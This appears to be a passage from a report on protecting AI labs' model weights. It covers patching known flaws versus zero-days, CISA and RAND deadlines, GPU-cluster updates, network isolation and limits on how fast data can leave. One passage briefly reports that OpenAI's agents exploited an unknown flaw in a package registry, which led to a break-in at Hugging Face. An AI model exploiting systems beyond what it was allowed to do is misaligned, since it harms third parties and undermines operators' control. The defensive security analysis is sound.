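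Known flaws are clearly the greater danger from amateurs and opportunists. For crime syndicates and states, RAND gives known flaws and individual zero-days the same score. The two may not be equally dangerous, since 81% and 99% would both be scored 5, but the scores do suggest that syndicates can use zero-days too. Syndicates and states differ more in their access to zero-days at scale, which RAND scores 2 for syndicates and 4 for states.

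Crime syndicates score lower on reported flaws without a full patch than on zero-days, even though a reported flaw should be easier to learn about. This is probably because the score includes the chance that the target has such a flaw. At any given time, there may be few flaws that a vendor knows about and hasn't fixed, whereas nearly all software has some that nobody has reported.

### How far to trust the scores

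The scores are RAND's rough averages of expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 from frontier AI companies, and most commented on only a minority of the attacks. The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. The scores in the syndicate column are for the most capable attacker in a very mixed group, so a typical criminal gang would do worse.

RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic security, including moderately frequent software updates. More recently, RAND wrote that most frontier developers might already have many of the measures in its lower security levels. If so, the scores are too high for a frontier lab, particularly for known flaws. Better patching would reduce the chance of success through a known flaw but do little about a zero-day.

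The scores date from 2024, and some have probably risen since. RAND marked the kinds of attack it thought could change very rapidly, including finding flaws in machine-learning software, but it did not mark any of the four in the table. All four should probably be marked now, because AI models can turn patches into exploits within hours and AI agents have found a zero-day during a real attack.

### What patching achieves against each attacker

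The scores can give a rough idea of how much a company would gain from removing every known flaw. The table below uses the middle of each range, so a score of 4 becomes 70%. It also assumes that an attacker's success with known flaws is independent of their success with zero-days. For example, an amateur has a 50% chance of succeeding with a known flaw and a 10% chance with a zero-day, so the chance of succeeding with at least one is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9), or 55%.

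| Attacker | Chance with a known flaw | Chance with a zero-day | Chance with either | Chance after perfect patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 50% | 10% | 55% | 10% |
| Professional opportunists | 70% | 30% | 79% | 30% |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | 70% | 70% | 91% | 70% |
| State operations of either type | 90% | 90% | 99% | 90% |

Patching every known flaw cuts an amateur's chance of success by 45 percentage points but a state's by only nine. Stopping every zero-day attack while leaving known flaws unpatched would also do little against a state, which would still have a 90% chance. Dealing with only one kind of flaw achieves little against an attacker who can use either.

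These numbers are only an illustration. The independence assumption is certainly wrong to some extent, since a company that patches badly is probably also bad at containing intruders. "Success" here means a useful step towards the weights, not stealing them. The calculation covers only one operation. A company may face many amateurs and opportunists in a year, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. This is a good reason to patch first even if each amateur is a minor threat.

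### Whether states would attack an AI lab

The case for patching first is much weaker if states are likely to attack the lab. RAND says the most capable nations can each carry out a standard state operation more than 100 times a year. Only a few companies train frontier models, so at least one of them would very likely be among a nation's top 100 targets. Top-priority operations are much rarer, but a model with serious military uses might well justify one.

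RAND argues that the price of an exploit is a poor guide to the cost of an attack. A state that maintains a stock of exploits can use each one several times, so attacking one more target costs much less than developing the exploit. Some people doubt that a state would risk an expensive zero-day on a company, because each use gives defenders a chance to discover the flaw, after which the attacker may lose it everywhere. But zero-days in AI software seem fairly cheap, judging by the modest prizes at Pwn2Own.

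The doubt is partly justified for unimportant targets. A spy who can get into a lab's experimental server through an old flaw has no reason to use a zero-day on it. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups exploited the SAP flaw after its patch came out. Patching therefore helps even against states, because it forces them to use more valuable tools and gives the lab a better chance of noticing unusual activity.

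### Whether patches arrive in time

Most organisations are far from perfect patching. SecurityWeek, citing Verizon's data, reports that organisations patched only 26% of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to full patching rose from 32 days to 43.

Part of the reason is that organisations had more to patch. The median organisation had 50% more of the catalogued flaws to deal with than a year earlier. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed high- or critical-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146.

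VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 give a rough limit on what faster patching could achieve, assuming that a patch came out on the day each CVE record appeared.

| Lab's patching | Flaws patched before the first known attack |
|---|---|
| Installs every patch within a month | 61% |
| Installs every patch at once | 77% |

Most of the benefit comes from patching everything within a month. Going from monthly to instant patching would protect the lab from at most another 15% of the flaws, and the remaining 23% would need some other defence. That 15% may include the most dangerous flaws, because attackers tend to move fastest on flaws that are easy to exploit and give them a lot of access.

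Some flaws are also outside the lab's control. Verizon says 48% of breaches now involve a third party, such as a supplier, up 60% from the previous edition of its report. If the flaw is in a supplier's system, the lab has to wait for the supplier to patch it.

Most companies don't patch in time, even though they could for most flaws. This strengthens the case for patching first. A company that has left three-quarters of its known exploited flaws unpatched can reduce its risk a lot through routine patching, while preparing for zero-days would leave all of those flaws in place.

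### The case for preparing for zero-days first

RAND sorts defences into five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger type of attacker than the last. From the third level up, it tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, which may include zero-days. The third level is for crime syndicates and insiders, so the assumption applies to them as well as to states.

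RAND also quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and that finding a bug there is "just a detail". The attack surface is all the places where an outsider's input can reach a system. Given enough time, such an attacker will find or buy a zero-day in whatever software they can reach, and will look for another if the lab patches it. The lab should therefore worry more about how much software an attacker can reach than about which flaws it knows of.

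Suppose a lab runs a fully patched workflow builder that anyone on the internet can use. On Dowd's view, the lab should still treat the server as vulnerable, and either remove it or cut it off from everything valuable. This is a good approach for a machine that can reach the weights, because defenders can count the programs that accept input from outside even though they can't count the zero-days in them.

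Assuming that an attacker has a zero-day is a cautious way to design a system, but it isn't an estimate of how often attackers will use one. A lab also can't remove its whole attack surface, because it has to accept prompts from customers and its researchers need new software. Patching is still necessary at the higher levels, and RAND asks for more frequent updates at the third level than at the first two.

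Dowd's argument also leaves out attackers who aren't persistent. Someone looking for computing power to mine cryptocurrency will usually go to another server if the old exploit doesn't work. A lab that neglected patching while it redesigned its network would be exposed to thousands of these attackers. Some of them sell or hand over their access to other groups. Earlier break-ins by another group were the third most common way into the networks Mandiant investigated, at 10%.

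### How the answer changes

Whether known flaws or zero-days are the greater danger depends mainly on who is attacking, what they want and how well the lab patches. The table below gives a rough judgement for three common cases.

| Attacker and target | Lab with many overdue patches | Lab that patches nearly everything within days |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals scanning for computing power or API keys | Known flaws, by a wide margin | Known flaws on systems the lab has forgotten |
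| Skilled extortionists who want company data | Known flaws | About equal |
| A state that wants the model weights | Either kind would probably do | Zero-days |

The first row is the least controversial. These criminals have plenty of other potential victims, so they have little reason to spend money on a particular lab. Even at a lab that patches well, they may find an old experimental server that nobody has updated.

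It is harder to judge which kind of flaw is the greater danger when the attackers are skilled extortionists. The Oracle campaign shows that they can get zero-days and use them against many companies at once, and a lab's finance or document system is as good a target as any other company's. But they also use known flaws when they can, so a lab with many overdue patches is much easier to attack.

Zero-days are the greater danger to the weights if a lab patches well, because it has few known flaws and fixes them quickly, while an attacker with $10 million can afford several zero-days. But the lab must also patch the machines around the weights. An attacker can break into a researcher's laptop or an old build server and use the credentials there to get closer to the weights. Known flaws may therefore still be the greater danger to a lab that patches only its most important machines, even if the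 lab doesn't realize it.

The harm from a breach also depends on what is stolen. A lab can replace stolen API keys in an afternoon, but it can't replace stolen weights or get them back. Spending heavily to protect the weights from zero-days can therefore make sense even if known flaws cause most of the lab's intrusions. For everything else, a lab with a long list of overdue patches should usually install those first.

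## How an AI lab can patch in time

Installing a patch on one server usually takes minutes. At a lab with thousands of machines, most of the delay comes from noticing that the patch exists, finding every copy of the flawed software, checking that the new version works, and restarting the machines at a time their users can accept.

NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) explains how large organisations can patch faster. It treats patching as routine maintenance, like servicing a company's vehicles, and advises organisations to make most decisions in advance, because nobody has the time or expertise to study each new flaw from scratch. The advice covers organisations of every kind, so a lab has to adapt it to GPU clusters and research code.

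### Knowing what needs a patch

A lab can't patch software it doesn't know it has. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend an inventory that covers every machine, down to individual packages and libraries. Organisations used to update such lists with a monthly or quarterly scan, but software now changes too fast for that, so automated tools should update the inventory constantly. Even then, the realistic goal is a nearly complete list.

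AI software is easy to miss. According to Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026), people often install Ray as a Python package rather than an ordinary application. Copies can therefore be on developers' computers, in containers and on cloud machines without appearing in a list of applications.

Flaws in bundled software are even harder to find. vLLM's video flaw was in the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV, and NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists Red Hat products that include vLLM. A lab that had recorded only the Red Hat product's name would have had to trace its components through vLLM and OpenCV to find the faulty code in FFmpeg. Some suppliers make this much easier by providing a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components.

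The inventory should also describe each machine, including who runs it, who can reach it and when it can restart. Two servers with the same version of Ray may need different patching deadlines if one holds login keys for the cluster that stores the model weights.

The lab then needs to learn about new flaws. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest subscribing to reports from vendors, security researchers and the National Vulnerability Database. A lab shouldn't rely on the database alone, because the LMDeploy advisory and the Transformers fix both came out before their CVE records. For the few dozen open-source programs that matter most, the lab should watch the repositories directly and have an engineer or an AI model read the changes in each release.

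A program can match each advisory against the inventory and create a task for whoever runs the affected machines. Souppaya and Scarfone list alternatives to installing a patch, such as turning off the flawed feature, removing the software or buying insurance. Insurance is of little use for model weights, since a payout doesn't get them back. Removal is often the best choice for an old workflow builder that nobody uses.

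### Four ways to rank a flaw

A large lab will usually have more open flaws than it can fix in a day, so it has to decide which to fix first. CVSS scores and the KEV catalogue can help, and so can two other public systems:

- **EPSS**, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model updates the estimate daily.
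- **SSVC**, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, is a decision tree. The user answers a few questions about the flaw and the affected system, and the answers lead to an action or a deadline.

The four systems can rate the same flaw very differently. CVE-2026-9540, which became public on 26 May 2026, lets an outsider disrupt a vLLM inference server over the network, but not run code on it. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) gives a CVSS score of 5.3 (medium severity) and an EPSS score of 0.43%. EPSS scores change over time, and CVELogic's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) shows 0.06% for 27 May. VulDB's *CVE-2026-9540 in vllm* (2026) reports that the flaw was not in the KEV catalogue.

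CISA answers most of the SSVC questions itself and publishes the results. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) reproduces CISA's answers for this flaw, dated the day it became public. An example exploit was available, and attackers could automate the attack but would gain only partial control. Under CISA's current rules, an organisation would have 14 days to fix the flaw on a server that outsiders can reach and 60 days on any other.

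A lab that worked only from the KEV catalogue would ignore this flaw, and one that sorted by EPSS would patch it late. The SSVC deadline seems the most sensible for a company whose customers depend on the server, because SSVC accounts for where the server is. A lab concerned only about the theft of its weights could reasonably wait longer.

A deadline helps little when the maintainer has no patch ready. VulDB's record describes a proposed fix for CVE-2026-9540 that was still awaiting acceptance. In the meantime, operators could limit who could reach the server, as Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* advised users of the three Red Hat products that included vLLM.

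The table below compares this flaw with another in vLLM, which lets a user crash certain servers by sending a 1×1-pixel image (Exploit Intel, *CVE-2026-22773*). The deadlines apply if neither flaw is in the KEV catalogue.

| | CVE-2026-9540 | CVE-2026-22773 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| EPSS score | 0.43% | 0.02% |
| Known exploit | Yes | No |
| Attackers can automate the attack | Yes | No |
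| Control gained | Partial | Partial |
| CISA deadline if outsiders can reach the server | 14 days | 60 days |
| CISA deadline otherwise | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

The one-pixel flaw ranks first under CVSS and second under EPSS and SSVC. Its CVSS score is higher because exploiting it brings down the whole server, but the attacker needs an account.

EPSS can mislead in other ways. vuln.today gives an EPSS score of 0.5% for a deserialization flaw in vLLM with a CVSS score of 8.8. That is almost the same EPSS score as for CVE-2026-9540, but exploiting the vLLM flaw would do much more harm. EPSS is also trained on detected attacks, so it is a poor guide to what a government might secretly do to one lab.

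The deserialization flaw affects only servers that run across several machines and use a caching mode that is off by default. A lab that doesn't use that mode doesn't urgently need to patch this flaw, regardless of its severity scores.

CVSS severity scores for the same flaw can differ. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25960* reports that GitHub's advisory gave one vLLM flaw a score of 5.4, while Feedly, a threat intelligence company, estimated 9.8. A lab that fixed only flaws scored 9 or above would have fixed this one only if it used Feedly's estimate.

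### CISA's deadlines

In June 2026, CISA issued new patching rules for US federal civilian agencies. Agencies previously had two weeks to fix a flaw newly added to the KEV catalogue. The new rules require them to fix the most dangerous flaws faster and let them put off the least dangerous. CISA (2026) said that attackers' use of AI might further shorten the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation.

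The deadline depends on whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them total control. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), each agency has to determine for itself whether outsiders can reach the machine, and CISA publishes the other three answers.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations:

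| Machine and attack | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't reach it; not automatable | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Outsiders can reach it; not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Outsiders can't reach it; automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
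| Outsiders can reach it; automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |

A flaw can get a three-day deadline without being in the catalogue. This helps with AI software, because the catalogue has been slow to add some of the flaws that attackers use against such software. A missing login check in a workflow builder on the open internet would typically qualify for the deadline, since attackers can automate the attack and gain total control.

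Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* points out that an agency can also change a deadline by changing who can reach the machine. Taking that workflow builder off the internet would extend its deadline from three days to 60, unless the flaw were already in the catalogue, in which case the deadline would stay at three days.

CISA used the three-day deadline for Ray when it added CVE-2025-62593 to the catalogue on 17 August 2026. This is the flaw that malicious websites could exploit through a developer's browser. Agencies had until 20 August to patch Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw*, but private companies had no legal deadline.

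Three days was a short time to find and upgrade every copy of Ray, but the fix had been available for nearly nine months, so a lab that upgraded before CISA's announcement could have avoided the rush. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that the flaw had a CVSS score of 9.4 and that a compromised advertisement could be enough to trigger it.

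When a flaw requires a check for intruders, a lab should save the contents of a computer's memory before patching, because a restart erases the memory, which may hold the only evidence of an attack. Inside Privacy describes CISA's suggested timetable, which starts when the flaw enters the catalogue. Within two hours, an agency should work out which systems are affected. Within a day, it should save the contents of memory and other evidence, then install the patch. It should finish a report on any intrusion within three days.

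CISA's rules are a good starting point for a lab's public servers, but they are too lenient for some internal machines. For example, a flaw in the Linux kernel might let an intruder with a restricted account become root on a GPU server. If outsiders can't reach the server, attackers can't automate the whole attack and the flaw isn't in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the rules let a federal agency leave it until the next major upgrade. That may be reasonable for an ordinary office server, but a lab that expects spies to get into its network should fix such a flaw much sooner on any machine that can read the model weights.

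### Testing and installing in stages

Testing a patch takes time, during which attackers may be working on an exploit. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest installing the patch first on a few machines, called canaries. If those machines run normally, the organisation installs it on more. For a routine update, technically skilled staff might use the new version for a few days, then a larger group of volunteers for a few weeks. In an emergency, the canary stage might last a few minutes to a few hours.

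An organisation can avoid arguing about each patch by sorting its machines into groups with similar needs and writing a plan for each group in advance. A lab might put laptops, inference servers, training clusters and build systems in separate groups. Under the plan for laptops, people could postpone a restart for a day or two, then lose network access until they install the update.

The order in which a lab patches its machines can matter as much as the speed. Suppose a lab has 1,000 servers and patches 50 a day, so it finishes in 20 days. An exploit appears on day 5, when 750 servers are still unpatched. That number falls steadily to zero over the next 15 days, averaging 375, so the total exposure is 375 × 15, or 5,625 server-days.

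Suppose outsiders can reach 50 of the 1,000 servers. If the lab patches in random order, about 38 of those 50 will still be unpatched on day 5, compared with none if it patches all 50 on the first day. The table also shows the result of doubling the patching speed but keeping the random order.

| Plan (invented numbers) | Servers open on day 5 | Total exposure after the exploit appears | Open servers that outsiders can reach on day 5 |
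|---|---|---|---|
| 50 a day, random order | 750 | 5,625 server-days | About 38 |
| 50 a day, reachable servers first | 750 | 5,625 server-days | 0 |
| 100 a day, random order | 500 | 1,250 server-days | About 25 |

Patching the reachable servers first doesn't change the total exposure, because the lab still patches 50 servers a day. But an attacker on the internet has to find another way in before they can use the flaw. Doubling the speed cuts the total by more than three-quarters but leaves about 25 servers open to anyone. A lab that reports only its total exposure, or the percentage of machines it has patched, would wrongly choose to double the speed.

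This calculation treats all internal servers as equal, which they aren't. After the 50 reachable servers, the lab should probably patch the internal servers that can read the weights or that hold credentials for many other machines.

### Checking the result and recording exceptions

Installing a patch doesn't always fix the flaw. A program already running may keep using the old code until someone restarts it. A container may start from an old image and bring the flaw back, or an administrator may restore an unpatched version from a backup. Souppaya and Scarfone therefore recommend automated checks that the patch has taken effect and stays in place.

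RAND describes a stricter check for software that affects the security of the weights. The lab keeps a protected reference copy of this software and frequently compares it with the copies on its machines. A difference may be a sign of an attack or just a mistake, but the lab needs to correct it either way.

These checks don't show whether the patch itself works. Version 0.15.1 of vLLM, for example, included a fix for a server-side request forgery flaw, but Wiz reports that attackers could bypass the fix until version 0.17.0. For its most important systems, a lab should retry the original attack and a few variations after the update.

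Some machines will miss their deadline, perhaps because the patch breaks an essential program or the supplier has stopped making patches. The lab should record the reason, who approved the delay, what protects the machine in the meantime and when the exception ends. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend reviewing all exceptions regularly, and an end date makes it harder to forget the review. If the same machines keep getting exceptions, the lab probably needs to replace them or make a separate plan for them.

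The number of exceptions isn't very informative on its own. When time is limited, leaving 10% of machines unpatched may be sensible if they are the least important ones, but not if they include the servers that hold the weights.

### What is different about GPU clusters

A large training job divides one calculation among thousands of GPUs that have to stay synchronised, so restarting one machine usually stops the whole job. Souppaya and Scarfone say an organisation may be unable to patch some systems in the ordinary way, including those that have to run for long periods without interruption, and a training cluster can look like one of these.

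Training jobs save checkpoints at regular intervals because hardware often fails in a large cluster. A lab can save a checkpoint, stop the job, update the machines and resume from the same point. It can also prepare updates in advance and install them when a hardware fault stops the job anyway.

Stopping a job to patch probably costs less than many researchers would expect. Suppose a job runs for 90 days on 8,000 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, for a total of about $34.6 million. If each stop wastes three hours across the whole cluster, one stop costs $48,000 and three cost $144,000, or about 0.4% of the total. These numbers are invented, and a failed restart could waste much more, but a few planned stops cost little compared with losing the model.

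Researchers have reason to object to driver updates. Each version of PyTorch is built for a particular version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, which in turn needs a sufficiently recent driver. Updating one of these can force the lab to update the others. A new driver can also change the course of training, so the lab should first do a short training run with each driver and compare the results. If the supplier also offers the security fix for an older series of drivers, the lab can install that version to limit other changes.

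Inference servers are easier to update because a lab usually runs many copies of the same model. An administrator "drains" a machine by sending it no new requests and letting it finish those it has. The machine then gets the update, restarts, reloads the model and starts taking requests again. Suppose a lab has 200 machines, can spare ten at a time, and needs an hour for each group. It can update all of them in 20 hours without interrupting service, well within a three-day deadline. A lab with no spare capacity would have to slow its service or take longer to patch.

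Live kernel patching replaces a faulty part of the Linux kernel while the machine is running, so a training job can continue. It works best for small fixes, and larger changes may still require a restart. It generally doesn't cover GPU drivers or firmware, which contain some of the flaws a lab most needs to fix. The lab also has to install the permanent fix, or the machine may start with the old kernel next time.

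Research code causes delays that build up slowly and are harder to see. Researchers often pin their packages, which means keeping each one at an exact version so that an experiment gives the same result next year. This is good scientific practice, but it also preserves every flaw in those versions. When the lab needs an urgent patch, it may have to install a year's worth of other upgrades first.

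A lab can keep pinned versions and still limit the danger. It can rebuild the standard research environment every few weeks with newer versions, run the team's tests on it, and make it the default for new projects. Researchers who need to repeat an old experiment can run the old environment on a machine without internet access or valuable credentials. This exception should also have an end date, because otherwise a temporary environment can easily run for years.

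### When the update is the danger

Installing updates quickly also has risks, because a new version can break other software and occasionally contains malicious code. The two LiteLLM incidents of spring 2026 show how hard it can be to choose the right speed. A lab that installed every release immediately could have received the malicious package in March, while one that always waited a week could have been breached through the flaw that attackers quickly exploited in April.

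Security tools can be compromised too. CISA's KEV catalogue now includes malicious code in Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws, according to Fixed Intel's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog*. Scanners and gateways are attractive targets because they often have access to many other systems.

A lab can avoid most of this dilemma by treating routine updates and security fixes differently. It loses little by waiting a week or two to install a release that only adds features, while other people try it and security companies examine it. When a release fixes a serious flaw that attackers can reach, waiting is usually riskier than installing it right away, since the flaw is already public.

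An attacker could exploit this policy by describing a malicious release as an urgent security fix. The lab should therefore check that the maintainers have published an advisory for the release and that the code changes match it. For an open-source program, an engineer can often copy only the corrected lines into the version the lab already uses. This adds much less unfamiliar code than a full upgrade, but the lab then has to maintain its own modified version.

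Souppaya and Scarfone also recommend checking that a patch is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it, preferably by automated means. This catches a file altered on its way to the lab. It doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the maintainer's account or build system, because the malicious release then looks authentic. RAND recommends the fourth security level of SLSA, a standard for documenting how software was built, but warns that SLSA doesn't prevent tampering with the source code or cover the other packages a program depends on.

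Canary machines offer some protection, provided they don't hold valuable credentials. A malicious package that steals passwords will steal whatever is on the canary, and the lab may not notice until later. The lab can also make all its machines install packages from an internal copy of the registry. Its security team then decides for the whole lab when a new version becomes available, and can withdraw a bad one.

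Breakage is more common than malice, but it is usually a weak reason to delay a patch for long. Souppaya and Scarfone argue that managers tend to see a failed patch as self-inflicted harm and a break-in as harm done by someone else. An organisation can choose when to patch and prepare to undo the change, but it can't choose when an attacker breaks in. This argument is strongest for a server that either works or doesn't, and weaker for a training run, where a bad update could do damage that nobody notices for weeks.

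### How fast is fast enough

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives example deadlines for software updates at different levels of security.

| RAND security level | Employees' devices | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 weeks | Up to a month if updating is difficult or risky |
| 2 | 7 days for security updates | 21 days for security updates |
| 3 | 2 days for critical security updates | 7 days for critical security updates |
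| 4 | Same as level 3 | Same as level 3 |

From the second level up, devices that miss the deadline lose access, and the deadlines also apply to firmware. At the third level, the lab also has to track all the software on its devices and block anything that makes the rules hard to enforce. At the fourth level, RAND asks the lab to reduce the amount of software that could need a patch, for example by allowing only approved applications on sensitive devices, but doesn't shorten the deadlines. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other packages, so a lab would have to do a lot of work to secure them or build its own.

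Many organisations would not meet even the first level, judging by the median of 43 days that Verizon reports for patching flaws in the KEV catalogue. A frontier lab with a large engineering staff should do much better.

A lab can cover the main weakness of both CISA's and RAND's patching deadlines by following whichever is shorter. CISA is stricter about the most dangerous flaws on public servers, allowing three days to RAND's seven. RAND is stricter about internal systems. At its second level, a production machine has to get every security update within about three weeks, including the kernel fix that CISA would let an agency leave until the next major upgrade.

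Even RAND's 2024 deadline of seven days could have been too slow for the attacks on LMDeploy and LiteLLM. But very few organisations could safely install every critical patch within 12 hours, and trying would leave little time for testing.

For these cases, Souppaya and Scarfone recommend preparing emergency mitigations in advance, so that an operator can turn off a feature or isolate a machine with an automated command. For an inference server, this could mean a tested switch that stops it from fetching images from web addresses. The lab could use the switch within minutes of an advisory, test the patch the next day, and turn the feature back on once every server has the fix.

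## What limits the damage when no patch exists

Suppose a lab learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of its servers and that the maintainer has no fix. The lab can still stop attackers from reaching the flaw or make the server less useful to anyone who breaks in. Some of these measures take hours, while others take years to build but also work against flaws that no defender knows about.

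### The first hours

The quickest remedy is usually to switch off the feature that contains the flaw. If customers need the feature, the lab can block requests that reach the faulty code, for example with a filter in front of the server. This keeps the service running but is less reliable, because whoever writes the filter may not know every route to the flaw.

The lab should then revoke every password, key and token that the server could read. It won't know at first whether an attacker has copied them, and replacing them is much less trouble than a second break-in. It should isolate the server before issuing new ones, since an intruder who is still there could copy those too, as happened with RAGFlow.

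An attacker may have had the exploit for months, so the lab also needs to look for signs of earlier use. These include accounts that nobody remembers creating, unexplained changes to settings, and connections to unfamiliar addresses. As with an urgent patch, the lab should save this evidence before it rebuilds the server.

Meanwhile, someone should report the flaw privately to the maintainer. The lab may be able to protect its own servers without help, but other operators will probably have to wait for the maintainer's patch.

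In July 2026, OpenAI mitigated a previously unknown flaw in its self-hosted package registry and reported it to the vendor on 6 July. But from 8 July, its agents exploited another previously unknown flaw in the same product, and that exploit led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's emergency measures included blocking the vulnerable paths, removing a shared credential from new jobs and restricting the requests agents could make. These steps were sensible but mostly dealt with the flaw OpenAI knew about. When a persistent attacker has found one unknown flaw in a product, the operator should expect them to find another. It is safer to cut the product off from anything valuable until someone has reviewed it thoroughly, even if work stops for a few days.

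### Fewer ways in

Removing an unnecessary service protects a lab from all of that service's flaws, including those nobody has found. This follows from Mark Dowd's point about the attack surface, and RAND makes reducing that surface the main theme of its third security level. At the fourth level, RAND wants so little exposed software that the security team can review all of it, often by hand. RAND suggests using stripped-down systems for sensitive devices, such as Chromebooks or Bottlerocket, a version of Linux made for running containers. These systems also produce fewer routine events, which makes an intruder's activity easier to notice.

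Network separation limits where an intruder can go after the first break-in. An intruder on an experimental server will have trouble reaching the model weights if that server can connect only to the two or three machines it needs. At RAND's fourth security level, the weights stay on physically separate equipment, and every connection to it passes through specialised hardware that accepts only a few simple requests and can't run arbitrary code. An intruder on a researcher's laptop might still be able to query the model, but would find it much harder to run a program on the equipment that stores the weights.

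Shared services are the usual weak point in network isolation. Isolated machines still need software packages, log storage and a way to check passwords, and the services that provide these are often connected to other networks. OpenAI concluded that denying its test machines direct internet access was not enough, because shared services gave them an indirect route.

OpenAI has since announced a new design for its research clusters. It is limiting outgoing connections to approved destinations and barring high-risk jobs from reaching the internet, directly or through another service. Those jobs can get web content only from a controlled cache. Untrusted code written by models has to run in a virtual machine, with separate network controls around the virtual machine and the cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services, and adding controls to stop a compromised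 service from changing its own network rules.

The new design assumes that an unknown flaw will sometimes give an attacker control of a machine or even a whole cluster, which seems correct given what happened in July. But some of the work was unfinished when OpenAI described it in August 2026, and this account relies on OpenAI's own description.

### Making a captured program less useful

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions they need. It can confine an attacker to one program instead of the whole machine, though it doesn't prevent the break-in. An inference server, for example, doesn't need to create administrator accounts or read the company's source code.

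RAND's third security level limits how many people can access the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data they can take out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that a lab couldn't protect its weights unless it cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

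Sandboxed parsing applies the same idea to software that reads outsiders' files. vLLM's video flaw was dangerous because the faulty decoder ran as part of a server that held the model. The server could instead pass each video to a small separate program with no access to the network or the weights, and take back only the decoded frames. An attacker who exploited the decoder would then control only that program, and would need a second flaw to get out of it. Here too, a virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container.

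Confidential computing protects the model's weights even from the machine's own administrator. The processor decrypts them only inside a protected area, which runs approved code and lets out nothing except the model's answers. An attacker with root access to the rest of the machine still couldn't read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

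Confidential computing still has gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's fifth security level, points out that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate their memory. A flaw there could expose the GPU too. Vendors also don't claim that commercial versions withstand physical attacks. And an attacker might leak data by combining operations that the hardware permits individually.

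### Removing whole kinds of flaw

Some design choices prevent an entire type of flaw, including instances nobody has found yet. Data-only file formats prevent pickle flaws, and memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most buffer overflows.

In Wang and colleagues' sample of AI projects, memory errors were much rarer than access-control mistakes, so adding proper permission checks would have prevented more flaws than switching to Rust. Memory-safe languages matter more in the lower-level software these projects depend on, such as kernels, drivers and media libraries, which are mostly written in C or C++.

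Rewriting existing code is difficult because there is so much of it. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report on model weights, says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading labs may have up to billions of lines. He wants DARPA to build on TRACTOR, its programme for translating C into Rust automatically, and he wants more work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. He does not estimate how many flaws either would remove from AI software. A lab could start with the small amount of code that sits between outsiders and the weights, where a rewrite is feasible and each flaw matters most.

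### Slowing the theft of weights

A frontier model's weights are large, so a lab can make them hard to steal by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them. The limit works no matter which flaw the attacker used to get in, especially if hardware enforces it, such as a cable that can't carry data any faster.

The limit has to be lower than one based on the full size of the weights. RAND warns that a thief could round each weight to four bits and still have a good model. Some models also consist of many parts that work on different inputs, and a quarter of such a model might be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their full size.

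The table below applies several of RAND's example limits to a one-terabyte (1,000 GB) model, assuming the thief uses the whole allowance.

| Example limit | Time to copy all 1,000 GB | Time to copy a useful 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher, 1 GB a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| 50 researchers, 1 GB a month each | 20 months | 2 months |
| Level 4: 5% of the weights' size a year | 20 years | 2 years |
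| Level 5: 50 GB a month from an isolated network | 20 months | 2 months |

The limit for one researcher is very safe, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could finish copying the model in two months. At the fifth level, several people have to approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and RAND expects such transfers to be rare, which helps offset a limit that looks loose. A larger model would take proportionally longer to copy.

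Limits like these are harder to apply to a model that serves the public. The fourth level's limit of 5% a year comes to about 1,600 bytes a second for a one-terabyte model. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 400 tokens a second, enough for eight customers who each receive 50. A lab could apply the limit to each server separately, but an attacker who controlled many servers could then copy a different part of the model from each.

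This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about limiting output. Some thought it was extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it was both ineffective and very disruptive. The first view seems closer to the truth for research and training machines, whose users can often manage with small outputs, and the second for a popular public service. The limit doesn't protect passwords or research ideas in either case, because they are so small that an attacker can extract them in seconds.

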